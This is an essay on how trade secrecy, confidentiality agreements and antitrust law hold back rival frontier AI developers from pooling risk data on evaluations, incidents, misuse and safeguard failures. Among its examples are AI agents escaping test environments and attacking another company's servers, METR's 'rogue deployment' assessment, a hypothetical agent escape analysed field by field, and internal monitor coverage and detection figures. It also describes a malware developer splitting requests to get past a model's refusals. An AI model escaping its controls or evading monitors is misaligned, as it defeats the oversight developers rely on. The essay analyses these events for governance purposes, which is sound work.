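# Trade secrecy, confidentiality and competition law as obstacles to pooling AI developers' risk data

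## What does pooling risk data mean, and why is it hard for rivals?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A developer's risk data is its non-public information about the dangers of its own models: what the models could do in tests, what went wrong in use, and who tried to abuse them. Pooling means combining the risk data of several developers, whether they see each other's data or only a combined result.

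Working out how much danger the AI industry as a whole creates requires some form of pooling, because no single company has all the data. But the companies are competitors, so a developer may not want its rivals to have its data, and competition law (antitrust law, in the United States) limits what rivals may tell one another.

### What the data consists of

Risk data comes in roughly six kinds.

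- Evaluation results come from tests of whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to misbehave. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal tests on the other's public models, an exercise that Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes. Results of the same tests on an unreleased model would be risk data in the strict sense.
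- Incidents are events in which something actually went wrong. In July 2026, by the account in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face.
- Near misses are events that could have ended in harm and did not. An agent that looks for a way out of its test environment, and fails only because an engineer happened to have closed a network connection, would be one.
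- Misuse records describe people who tried to use a model for harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation that used Claude, the company's model, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.
- Safeguard failures are cases in which a user gets round a model's protections. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) tells of a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests the model refused. The developer asked for innocuous-looking pieces of code instead, and probably assembled them elsewhere.
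- Risk estimates are a developer's own judgements of how likely and how severe a harm is, for instance the probability that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts such estimates as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes.

Some of these examples are public because the developer chose to publish them or because the event was too large to hide. The published cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel the company had found, not as typical misuse, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from them.

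### Why separate reports do not add up

Suppose a criminal group wants to break into a power company. It asks developer A's model to polish emails to the company's staff, developer B's to debug a program for controlling a computer remotely, developer C's to summarise what is publicly known about the company's engineers, and developer D's to translate documents it has already stolen. A bans two accounts for phishing, B bans one for malware, and C and D each flag a few odd requests but take no further action. All four write honest reports about minor cases, but someone who reads all of them still does not learn that anybody attacked a power company.

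The error can also be an overcount. If each of the four published the number of malicious groups it had caught, a reader who added up the numbers would count one group four times. To avoid this, a person or a program has to match the underlying records, such as email addresses, payment details, fragments of code and habits of phrasing.

Something close to this has happened. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an influence operation Anthropic had disrupted earlier that year was the work of an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, under the name "A2Z". Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported the same link. OpenAI credited Anthropic's public reporting with making the connection possible, so the discovery depended on Anthropic's decision to publish enough detail.

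A developer can usually see only what happens on its own service. In the same report, OpenAI described a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and also looked into automating the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model. Anthropic likewise wrote in its November 2025 espionage report, quoted by the blog mbgsec (2025), that it could see only how people used Claude. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on research by Google, describes an actor whose software could send queries to Claude, Gemini or Codex, the products of three different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) states that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that attackers may use different AI models at different points of an operation.

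The published cases show that this happens but not how often, because each company chooses which cases to publish and sees only its own side of them. Developers share some technical indicators with one another privately, so they probably have a better picture than the public does, but outsiders can't tell how much better.

Misuse is the easiest example, but the same gap exists for other dangers, such as the risk that AI agents a developer uses internally might escape its control. A careful report from one company doesn't show what happens at the others, and one badly monitored company might matter more than several well-monitored ones.

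Developers' risk data would be hard to combine even if it were all in one place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unsolved how to combine evaluations, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies (experiments that measure how much more people can do with a model than without it) into one coherent model of risk. Two developers may test for the same danger with different tasks and different pass marks. Pooling would let an analyst notice these differences, but it would not by itself produce a single risk figure for the industry.

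### Proposals for an industry-wide account

Before the current generation of models, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that AI developers share more information about incidents, including through collaborative channels. The paper focused on how outsiders could check developers' claims and did not propose a running total of the industry's risk.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has proposed something like pooling. Its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, sets out a plan to regularly assess each company's risk from loss of control and combine the results into public, industry-wide assessments. METR wanted the work to inform both government tracking of risk and the companies' own risk management.

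A first attempt followed within months, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time, but could not have made them highly robust. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

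Governments have less in place. An account held by a government would probably begin with incident reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for a group of indicators that includes incident reporting and near-miss sharing.

### Four ways to pool

The simplest way to pool risk data is direct exchange, in which one developer hands data to another. Felstead prefers it for close technical work because engineers from two companies can examine a problem together and make binding commitments to each other. He lists safety incidents, near misses and test methods among the things they might exchange. Direct exchange also reveals the most to a rival. The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic covered only models that were already public. Felstead counts this as a shortcoming, but it was an understandable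 place to start because working with public models reveals less.

A second way to pool data is through a private intermediary, which receives data from several developers and controls what it releases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, runs one such channel for its members. In METR's pilot, by contrast, the companies gave their data to METR and not to each other. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report that the companies had no right to veto. METR acknowledges the arrangement's limits. Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the release of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise what concerned them, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons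 between companies. Readers can therefore learn about the industry as a whole, but the public report gives them little help in working out which developer is the problem.

The holder can instead be a government. Unlike METR, a government can compel companies to report, and they can't quietly withdraw from a legal duty. But a duty to report needs a trigger. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes incident reporting as a one-way notice to an authority after an event that meets defined criteria. It argues that many near misses will fall below any sensible threshold and should go through voluntary channels. The Forum speaks for companies that would have to report, so it is unsurprising that it favors narrow duties. Its point about the trigger still holds, because a database of serious incidents would miss most of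 the small signals in the power-company example.

In the fourth form, nobody sees the inputs. Secure multiparty computation uses cryptography to let several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Four developers could in principle use it to learn how many banned groups appear in more than one company's records without sharing their files. A secure enclave uses hardware for a similar purpose. It is a protected area of a computer that runs agreed code on data the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. Brundage and colleagues recommended work on privacy-preserving machine learning and secure enclaves in 2020, though to make claims about AI systems easier to verify, not to pool risk data. One drawback of hiding the inputs is that a company could leave out its worst cases without anyone noticing, unless a separate check catches it.

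### Three obstacles, often taken for one

When developers say that they cannot share risk data because it is "sensitive", they may mean any of three things.

The first harm is commercial. A rival learns valuable information, for example that a certain training method works or that a competitor's next model is much better at finding software flaws. This harm happens as soon as the rival's staff read the document, even if no one breaks the law.

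The second harm is the loss of legal protection. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A developer that shares its test results without conditions may find that a court no longer regards them as secret, and then it cannot stop anyone from using them. This harm is separate from the first. A secret survives if a rival reads it under a strict confidentiality agreement, but a document posted on a public website can lose its protection even if no competitor ever looks at it.

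The third obstacle is that the exchange itself may break competition law. The concern is competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public information that could change how a rival competes, such as prices, costs, capacity, product plans or release dates. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts mainly apply two tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements, such as price-fixing, without inquiring into their effects. Under the rule of reason, which applies in most US antitrust cases, they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

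Felstead doubts that genuine safety collaboration would break the law, and expects courts to uphold most of it under the rule of reason. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes technical data about threats from information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. An agreement to slow development is riskier, because a court could see it as restricting output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors about such an agreement, and Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit alleging that four developers made one. The suit is not about risk data, but it helps explain the general fear of antitrust liability, because private plaintiffs can sue whatever the enforcement agencies think.

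Apart from trade secrecy, confidentiality and competition law, companies worry about being penalized or sued, because a record of a safeguard failure can become evidence against the company that wrote it. The Frontier Model Forum lists regulatory penalties and legal liability, alongside competitive disadvantage, as reasons companies are reluctant to share.

The three obstacles are worth separating because a remedy for one does little for the others. For example, a single record might show that a developer's unreleased model has passed a hacking test that its predecessor failed, and that the company plans to release the model in March.

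A statute exempting the sharing of such records from antitrust law would remove the third obstacle. But a rival who received a record would still learn what is coming and when, and if the developer sent it without confidentiality terms, the exemption would not preserve the trade secret.

Suppose instead that the two companies sign a strict confidentiality agreement. The secret keeps its legal protection, but the rival's managers still know about the March release and will find it hard to ignore when planning their own. The agreement also doesn't exempt the companies from competition law, and a private understanding between rivals about release dates is close to the kind of collusion that law is meant to prevent.

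Several developers could use cryptography to compute joint results without any company seeing another's records. This would remove most of the trade secrecy obstacle and, if the system works, most of the confidentiality obstacle. Whether it also resolves the competition law obstacle depends on what they compute. A competition authority would have little reason to object to a count of the criminal groups active on more than one platform. But if the developers computed the average planned release date of everyone's next model, each would learn roughly how long it could delay its own, despite the encryption.

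## What do rival developers share today, and what do they say stops them?

The best-documented channel between rival developers is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its operating revenue at $3 million for FY 2025, and everyone on its board works for a member company.

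### The Forum's agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks particular to frontier AI. The Forum had spent about a year settling its scope with the members' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get round a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse) are the obvious example.
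- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attempt and what technical traces it leaves.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, hacking, or operating autonomously.

A company that receives information may use it only for the nine purposes the Frontier Model Forum lists, which include threat detection, incident response, model evaluations and safety research. The entry on model development covers only safety-specific work, such as generating training examples to close a known gap. So if Anthropic told Google about a prompt that gets models to explain how to grow a pathogen, Google could train Gemini to refuse it, but could not use what it had learned about Claude's knowledge of biology to plan a competing product.

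By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum reports that the sharing has improved safety at member companies. That may well be true, but the Forum is describing its own work, and the update doesn't give the number of items shared or name the companies that contributed them.

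The agreement covers safeguard failures well, and misuse and evaluation results in part. Its published categories don't mention near misses or a developer's own risk estimates. An agent's attempt to escape from a test environment might count as a capability of concern, since that category includes autonomy. But the agreement is voluntary, so a company can choose not to share the incident.

Only Forum members take part in the sharing. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, is not a member, and neither is any startup or smaller developer, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out. To join, a company has to show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. The safety condition is understandable, but it works against pooling, because the data most needed for an industry-wide account is that of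 developers with careless practices. The Forum said in February 2026 that it would pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models under a separate arrangement. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators, but he doesn't cite a statement from either company. Trade secrecy would explain the choice just as well. The exercise does show that two competitors can test the safety of each other's models without an antitrust exemption.

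### Distillation

Distillation is the most useful case for finding out what holds developers back, because here they have a commercial reason to cooperate.

Distilling a model means training another model on its outputs. Developers do this legitimately, for instance to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. In adversarial distillation, an outsider distils a developer's model without permission. The outsider sends the model many hard problems, gets it to write out its reasoning as well as its answers, and trains a new model on the results. The new model acquires much of the original's ability but not necessarily its safeguards.

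The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* explains that such distillation is hard to detect because every common method also has innocent uses. A student who asks for a worked solution to a physics problem sends much the same request as someone building a training set. The difference may show only in the pattern of requests across many accounts. If the person building the training set divides the work between Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, no single company sees the whole pattern.

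Just Security cites a list by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, of what the companies could usefully share: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt, without sending each other the prompts.

Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Every American developer loses if a competitor can copy its work cheaply. Reporting such an attack is also less embarrassing than reporting a near miss, which may make a company look careless rather than like a victim. Commercial rivalry and embarrassment should therefore be weaker obstacles to sharing data on distillation than to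 sharing most risk data. If companies still hold back, the law is a more plausible explanation.

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, said the companies were unsure how much antitrust law let them share and wanted the government to clarify this.

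### What the Forum's director told Congress

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security on 4 June 2026. In his written statement, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He added in a footnote that guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable.

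Meserole was more specific when Representative Vince Fong asked how the United States could avoid a world that depends on Chinese models. He said the lead of American models had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six, and that he thought distillation was part of the reason. He added that the information needed to counter distillation was spread across many companies. According to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, he then said that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it at all because of antitrust concerns. The House Committee on Homeland Security's own summary of the hearing, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership*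 (2026), quotes his remarks about the shrinking lead but omits those about antitrust.

This is consistent with the April report, since the companies could have been sharing some signs of distillation while avoiding any discussion of a joint response. It also means that Just Security slightly overstates the case when it writes that American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation.

Meserole's answer is the best evidence that antitrust law deters sharing. He was under oath, he was describing his own organisation, and he named a specific conversation that had not taken place. But the developers fund the Forum, which he runs, and they would benefit from the clearer guidance he asked for. He made that request even though the Forum has a policy against lobbying and he said he wasn't there to advocate particular policies. He described caution within the Forum and didn't claim that anyone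 had found a particular exchange to be illegal. His answer also doesn't cover what two companies might say to each other privately.

Distillation is also an unusual case in law, because countering it could mean that rivals agree to cut off the same customers, which goes further than comparing technical traces. Just Security discusses a further step, in which developers would offer new models only to trusted partners for an initial period. This works only if every company with a comparable model does it, and a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output. Lawyers have good reason to be nervous about that, but much less reason to be nervous about a description of how an agent got past its monitoring. The silence about countering distillation may therefore be weak evidence of why companies don't share their near misses.

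### Is antitrust the main obstacle?

Just Security calls antitrust fears a central factor deterring developers from working together on AI risks. Apart from Meserole's testimony, its evidence is mainly public requests from the companies and accounts of cautious in-house lawyers.

Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that antitrust clarity would help determine whether and how laboratories can collaborate on safety standards, and Just Security attributes similar appeals to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These appeals are first-hand evidence of what the companies want, but weaker evidence of what stops them from sharing. A company loses nothing by asking for clarity, and citing legal advice sounds better than admitting that it would rather keep information from its rivals.

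Some companies want more than clarity about antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. Even if it isn't, there is reason to treat complaints about antitrust law with some care when they come from companies that want to be exempt from it.

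The accounts of in-house lawyers' concerns are second-hand. According to a Just Security article, employees of some leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason there isn't more collaboration. The article also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI predicting that risk-averse legal teams would be unlikely to allow much communication between ordinary employees of different companies. The article's writers disclose that they developed a legislative proposal on the subject and that their organisation advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill, which would protect such collaboration from antitrust liability.

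Still, their account is believable. Suppose a researcher at Anthropic notices that an agent has found a way round a type of monitoring that OpenAI probably uses too. Writing to a counterpart at OpenAI would take ten minutes, but finding out whether the message is legally safe could take weeks, because the answer depends on the details. The researcher has other work to do and never writes the message, although nobody has forbidden it. The wait could be longer at a startup with no antitrust lawyer.

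In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce US antitrust law, found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because they had received advice that doing so might raise antitrust concerns. This is probably the best independent support for the claim that fear of legal trouble deters useful sharing, since the agencies had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. However, the finding concerns cybersecurity rather than AI, and it doesn't show how much sharing was lost.

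In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver to work together on it, according to an Asianet Newsable report based on a Bloomberg story. Anthropic, by contrast, had proposed a limited waiver, according to Business Today, which also cites a report by The Information that the companies were working on an industry standards body.

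Lehane is no more neutral than Meserole, because a company that is already talking to its rivals can hardly say it needs a waiver to do so. Both may be right, since companies can discuss safety standards without sharing customers' account data or jointly deciding whom to block.

The risk of a lawsuit is also real. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has said any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. That is somewhat reassuring about government action, but it doesn't prevent private lawsuits. After only days of public talk about a slowdown, private plaintiffs sued, claiming potential harm to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News.

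Companies also withhold information where antitrust matters less. In METR's pilot, they gave no data to each other but still controlled which of their non-public facts METR could disclose. Competition law can apply to exchanges through a third party, so it may have played some part, but secrecy and reputation are simpler explanations. A developer can also publish its own near misses without any agreement with a rival, which carries far less antitrust risk than a private exchange. If antitrust were the main obstacle, companies would probably publish them much more often. Just Security itself accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation, and the Forum also names liability and regulatory penalties.

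Fear of antitrust law probably prevents a joint response to distillation and slows informal contact between engineers. But the claim that it is the main obstacle to sharing risk data rests mostly on statements by people who want the law changed or clarified. Neither Just Security nor Felstead cites any measurement of how much sharing this fear prevents.

To measure how often legal concerns block sharing, the Forum could ask each member how many exchanges its staff proposed in a year, how many its lawyers stopped, and on what grounds. But companies would be reluctant to reveal legal advice, and the count would miss exchanges that nobody bothered to propose. A change in the law would be a better test. If Congress passed the Schiff–Banks bill and developers began to share distillation data freely but kept their near misses private, that would show antitrust had been the obstacle only where the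 companies already wanted to cooperate.

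## What could a competitor learn from a developer's risk data, and when is it a trade secret?

Even if antitrust law permitted every exchange, a developer would still worry about what a rival could learn from its records. Google would learn almost nothing about OpenAI's business from some of OpenAI's risk data, but other data would save it months of work.

### What each kind of data reveals

Rivals can use a dangerous-capability score on an unreleased model to estimate how far behind they are. Outsiders could try this in August 2026, when Anthropic's risk report disclosed an internal "Model 2" that the company did not plan to release. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, a lead that the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, put at about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model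 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and thezvi presumed that the new model was several releases ahead for internal work. The two estimates are very different, so the inference is rough. A rival's staff could probably do better, because they know how scores on their own unreleased models relate to usefulness in practice.

The date of a test can reveal that a model is about to be released. METR's Lucas Sato has mentioned an interim report on GPT-5 that METR sent to OpenAI on 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model within a week. The date is harmless now, but a competitor that learned it on 2 August could have rushed out its own announcement.

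Elicitation methods get a model to perform at its best, for instance by giving it tools or letting it attempt a problem many times. Evaluators need them because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full ability understates the danger. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered it plausible that Claude Opus 4 could reliably do hour-long programming tasks if the software around it took a vote over, say, 1,000 attempts. That would be too expensive to be practical, but if a developer found a cheap way to get the same gain, rivals who learned the method could use it to improve their own products. This makes elicitation methods more valuable to rivals than test scores.

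Incident logs often reveal information that has little to do with the incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run for eleven months on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. The disclosure also shows that roughly 50,000 people produced those 133 million exchanges, about 12 million a month. A rival can use these figures to estimate how much human feedback Anthropic collects. Anthropic published them anyway, and says it did so partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gap.

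Near-miss reports reveal much the same information, plus which control worked. Misuse records can expose customers and show how a developer recognises abusers. Reports of safeguard failures mostly show a rival which defences don't work, and that is usually the reason for sharing them.

Risk estimates vary the most in how much they reveal to a competitor. In the same August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A competitor can do little with that information. The reasons behind a rating reveal more, because an argument that a model can't do something dangerous usually has to describe what the model can do.

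### One incident, field by field

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at developer A, and A writes a full internal report. This hypothetical incident resembles several that developers disclosed in 2026.

| What A's report contains | Needed to account for risk? | Useful to a rival? | What A could send instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date: 3 March | Roughly, to follow trends | Yes, as a hint about release | "First quarter" |
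| Model: "Heron", due out in April | Only whether it is public | Yes | "Unreleased model" |
| Score: 31 of 40 hacking tasks solved | Yes | Yes | Above or below an agreed level |
| Method: 64 parallel attempts and a program that picks the best | Roughly | Yes | "More than standard effort" |
| Cause: an engineer left a network rule open | Yes | Hardly | The same, once A has closed the gap |
| Action: the agent entered an outside server with a password it found | Yes | Hardly | The same |
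| Victim: Northway Bank, which is trying out A's fraud-detection product | Only the sector, and a way to spot duplicates | Yes | "A bank" |
| Response: a monitor noticed after 40 minutes and staff stopped the agent after 95 | Yes | A little, as a sales argument | The same |
| Alarm setting: 200 connections an hour | No | Hardly, but an attacker would want it | Nothing |
| Frequency: one escape in 12,480 runs | Yes | A little, as a sign of A's testing budget | "One in about 12,000" |
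| The agent's full written reasoning | Yes, to judge its motive | Yes, as training material | A reviewer's summary |

An analyst can still use the shortened record to count the escape, calculate a rate and compare A's response time with other companies'. The record omits the customer, the product, the release date and the method, which the analyst doesn't need in detail.

Removing the bank's name does make the record less useful. If Northway reports the break-in itself, an analyst who reads "a bank" in A's record can't tell that the two reports describe one event. A could add a hash of the bank's name, but a rival could hash the name of every bank and look for a match, so the hash should go only to an intermediary. Misuse records have a similar problem. Anthropic (2026) refers to malicious actors by its own code labels, such as GTG followed by a number, and nobody could match such a label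 to OpenAI's name for the same group without more information. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a rival may also guess that an unnamed record is A's.

The agent's reasoning is the hardest field to replace. People who distil a model want its written-out reasoning most, and that reasoning is also the best available evidence of why an agent did something. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter for both the prompts and the reasoning traces behind three break-ins by the company's models. As a compromise, a reviewer could read the traces on A's premises and write the summary.

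According to the same letter, Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 test runs covered. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about two per 100,000, but how to interpret that rate depends on whether most of the runs were hacking exercises or short quizzes. A broad description of the runs would reveal little to a rival, and without one the count is nearly useless for pooling.

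### The legal tests

A rival's interest in a record doesn't make the record a trade secret. The US definition is in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), which the Defend Trade Secrets Act amended in 2016. The EU definition is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Before the directive, protection varied markedly between member states, as Dubey notes in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (2026). The US statute combines secrecy and value in one clause, but the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries, separates them, which gives the same three elements as the directive:

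- The information must actually be secret. Under the US test, people who could profit from it must not generally know it or be able to find it out readily by proper means. Until 2016 the statute asked what "the public" knew. The EU test asks about the circles that normally deal with such information. A jailbreak that every frontier developer knows therefore fails both tests, even if the public has never heard of it.
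- The information must be valuable because it is secret. The US text accepts potential as well as actual economic value, and the EU text requires commercial value.
- The holder must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, or in the EU's wording "reasonable steps under the circumstances". Limiting access and requiring confidentiality agreements are the obvious ones.

Both definitions cover more than technology. The US statute lists financial and business information, and the preamble to the European Union's directive mentions customers, suppliers and business plans. Northway's name and Heron's release date could therefore qualify as trade secrets, as could the elicitation method.

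Both laws let rivals work out a secret for themselves. The US statute excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from "improper means". In the EU, lawful acquisition includes independent discovery and testing a publicly available product, according to a summary by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

A benchmark score can stop being a trade secret as soon as the model is released. While Heron is unreleased, no outsider can test it, the score shows the size of A's lead, and A can restrict who sees it, so all three elements of a trade secret are probably present. Once A releases Heron, anyone can run a public benchmark on it and get much the same score. A score on a private test, or one that depends on a secret elicitation method, might remain protected for longer.

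A safeguard's failure rate is less clearly a trade secret. Suppose A's monitor misses 9% of attacks, and A has guarded that number and kept it secret. The secrecy still may not have economic value, because a rival couldn't use the number to build a better monitor. The rival could use it to win customers, and disclosure would certainly embarrass A, but it isn't obvious that the statute counts embarrassment as economic value. A breakdown by type of attack would have a stronger claim, because it would show a competitor which defences are worth paying for.

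A red-team prompt set, the prompts testers use to attack a model, probably has the best claim of the three. The set can be secret even if many of its prompts are already on the internet, because US law expressly covers compilations and the EU test considers the "precise configuration and assembly" of the parts. The set is also expensive to build, and a rival who obtained it would avoid that expense. The claim would be weaker if A had sent the set to dozens of contractors without any confidentiality terms.

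### Keeping protection and losing it

A confidentiality agreement can preserve a shared trade secret by creating a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. Under the US statute, recipients who know they received the secret under such a duty misappropriate it if they use or disclose it without consent. The agreement is also evidence that the owner took reasonable measures to protect it.

For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a small METR team non-public material under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. METR (2026) describes sorting such information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. The agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, but METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto.

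An agreement between direct rivals is harder to enforce. If B reads A's score in confidence and then speeds up its own release, B can say it had planned to anyway. Independent discovery is lawful, so A would have to show that B used the secret, and a change of schedule leaves little evidence of that.

If A instead emails its prompt set to B without any terms, B can argue that it never had a duty to keep the set secret and that A's measures to protect it were not reasonable. A may still be protected if it sent the set by mistake. The US statute also covers a recipient who learns that information is a trade secret and arrived by mistake before materially changing position in reliance on it. An engineer at B who opens a misdirected file and realises what it is therefore can't simply keep using it.

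### Do developers claim too much?

Critics of secrecy reasonably complain that "commercially sensitive" covers far more than trade secrets, and that the company decides what it covers. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 says the company removed text that would increase misuse, as well as "commercially sensitive or proprietary information" whose publication had no commensurate public benefit. The report doesn't claim that all of the commercial information would legally qualify as a trade secret.

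Outsiders have reviewed some of these decisions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions, four of which Anthropic attributed to protecting intellectual property. One of the four contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could publish part of another passage with little harm to itself, but concluded that disclosing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. METR's 2025 review reached a similar conclusion about redactions covering training methods, data filtering and differences between model generations, which it said would plausibly benefit competitors.

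The August 2026 report is a worse example. Anthropic had Claude review a draft, and Claude objected that the company had redacted an entire incident, one of the most informative about model alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair and published the report without the incident. A model's review of its own developer's report is unusual evidence, but few others have seen the passage, and judging by the table above, an abstracted version is often possible.

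Information withheld without a visible redaction may be the larger part of the problem. The section on automated research that METR reviewed in spring 2026 had no redactions, yet it relied heavily on non-public evidence, including a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had written that none of them believed Claude Opus 4.6 met its threshold for automating research. METR learned in private correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR judged the published statement inaccurate. That fact seems unlikely to have helped a competitor, and no redaction showed readers that it was missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

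Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic because Anthropic marks its redactions and invites comment on them. This does not show that Anthropic hides more than its rivals do, since a company that publishes no comparable report has no redactions to count.

### Secrets from rivals and secrets from attackers

Developers can fairly argue that some details are dangerous no matter who has them. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* omits an appendix, including its title, "for public safety considerations". It also omits part of a note on the rule that a second employee must approve access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The missing text would be more useful to someone trying to steal the weights than to a competitor such as OpenAI, which has its own security staff and doesn't need to copy the rule.

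The same report includes other details that might be useful to a saboteur. A monitor of Claude's coding work inside the company covers at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, and it caught 91% of the attacks in a test of 187 subtle cases. A majority of users, according to the report, automatically approve code changes and simple commands. Because Anthropic published these weaknesses, its safety redactions are somewhat more believable, though readers still can't check them.

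Commercial secrecy protects a developer's advantage over rivals, and security secrecy keeps useful information from attackers. Trade secret law fits only commercial secrecy well. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent may have no commercial value to the developer, but publishing it would still be reckless.

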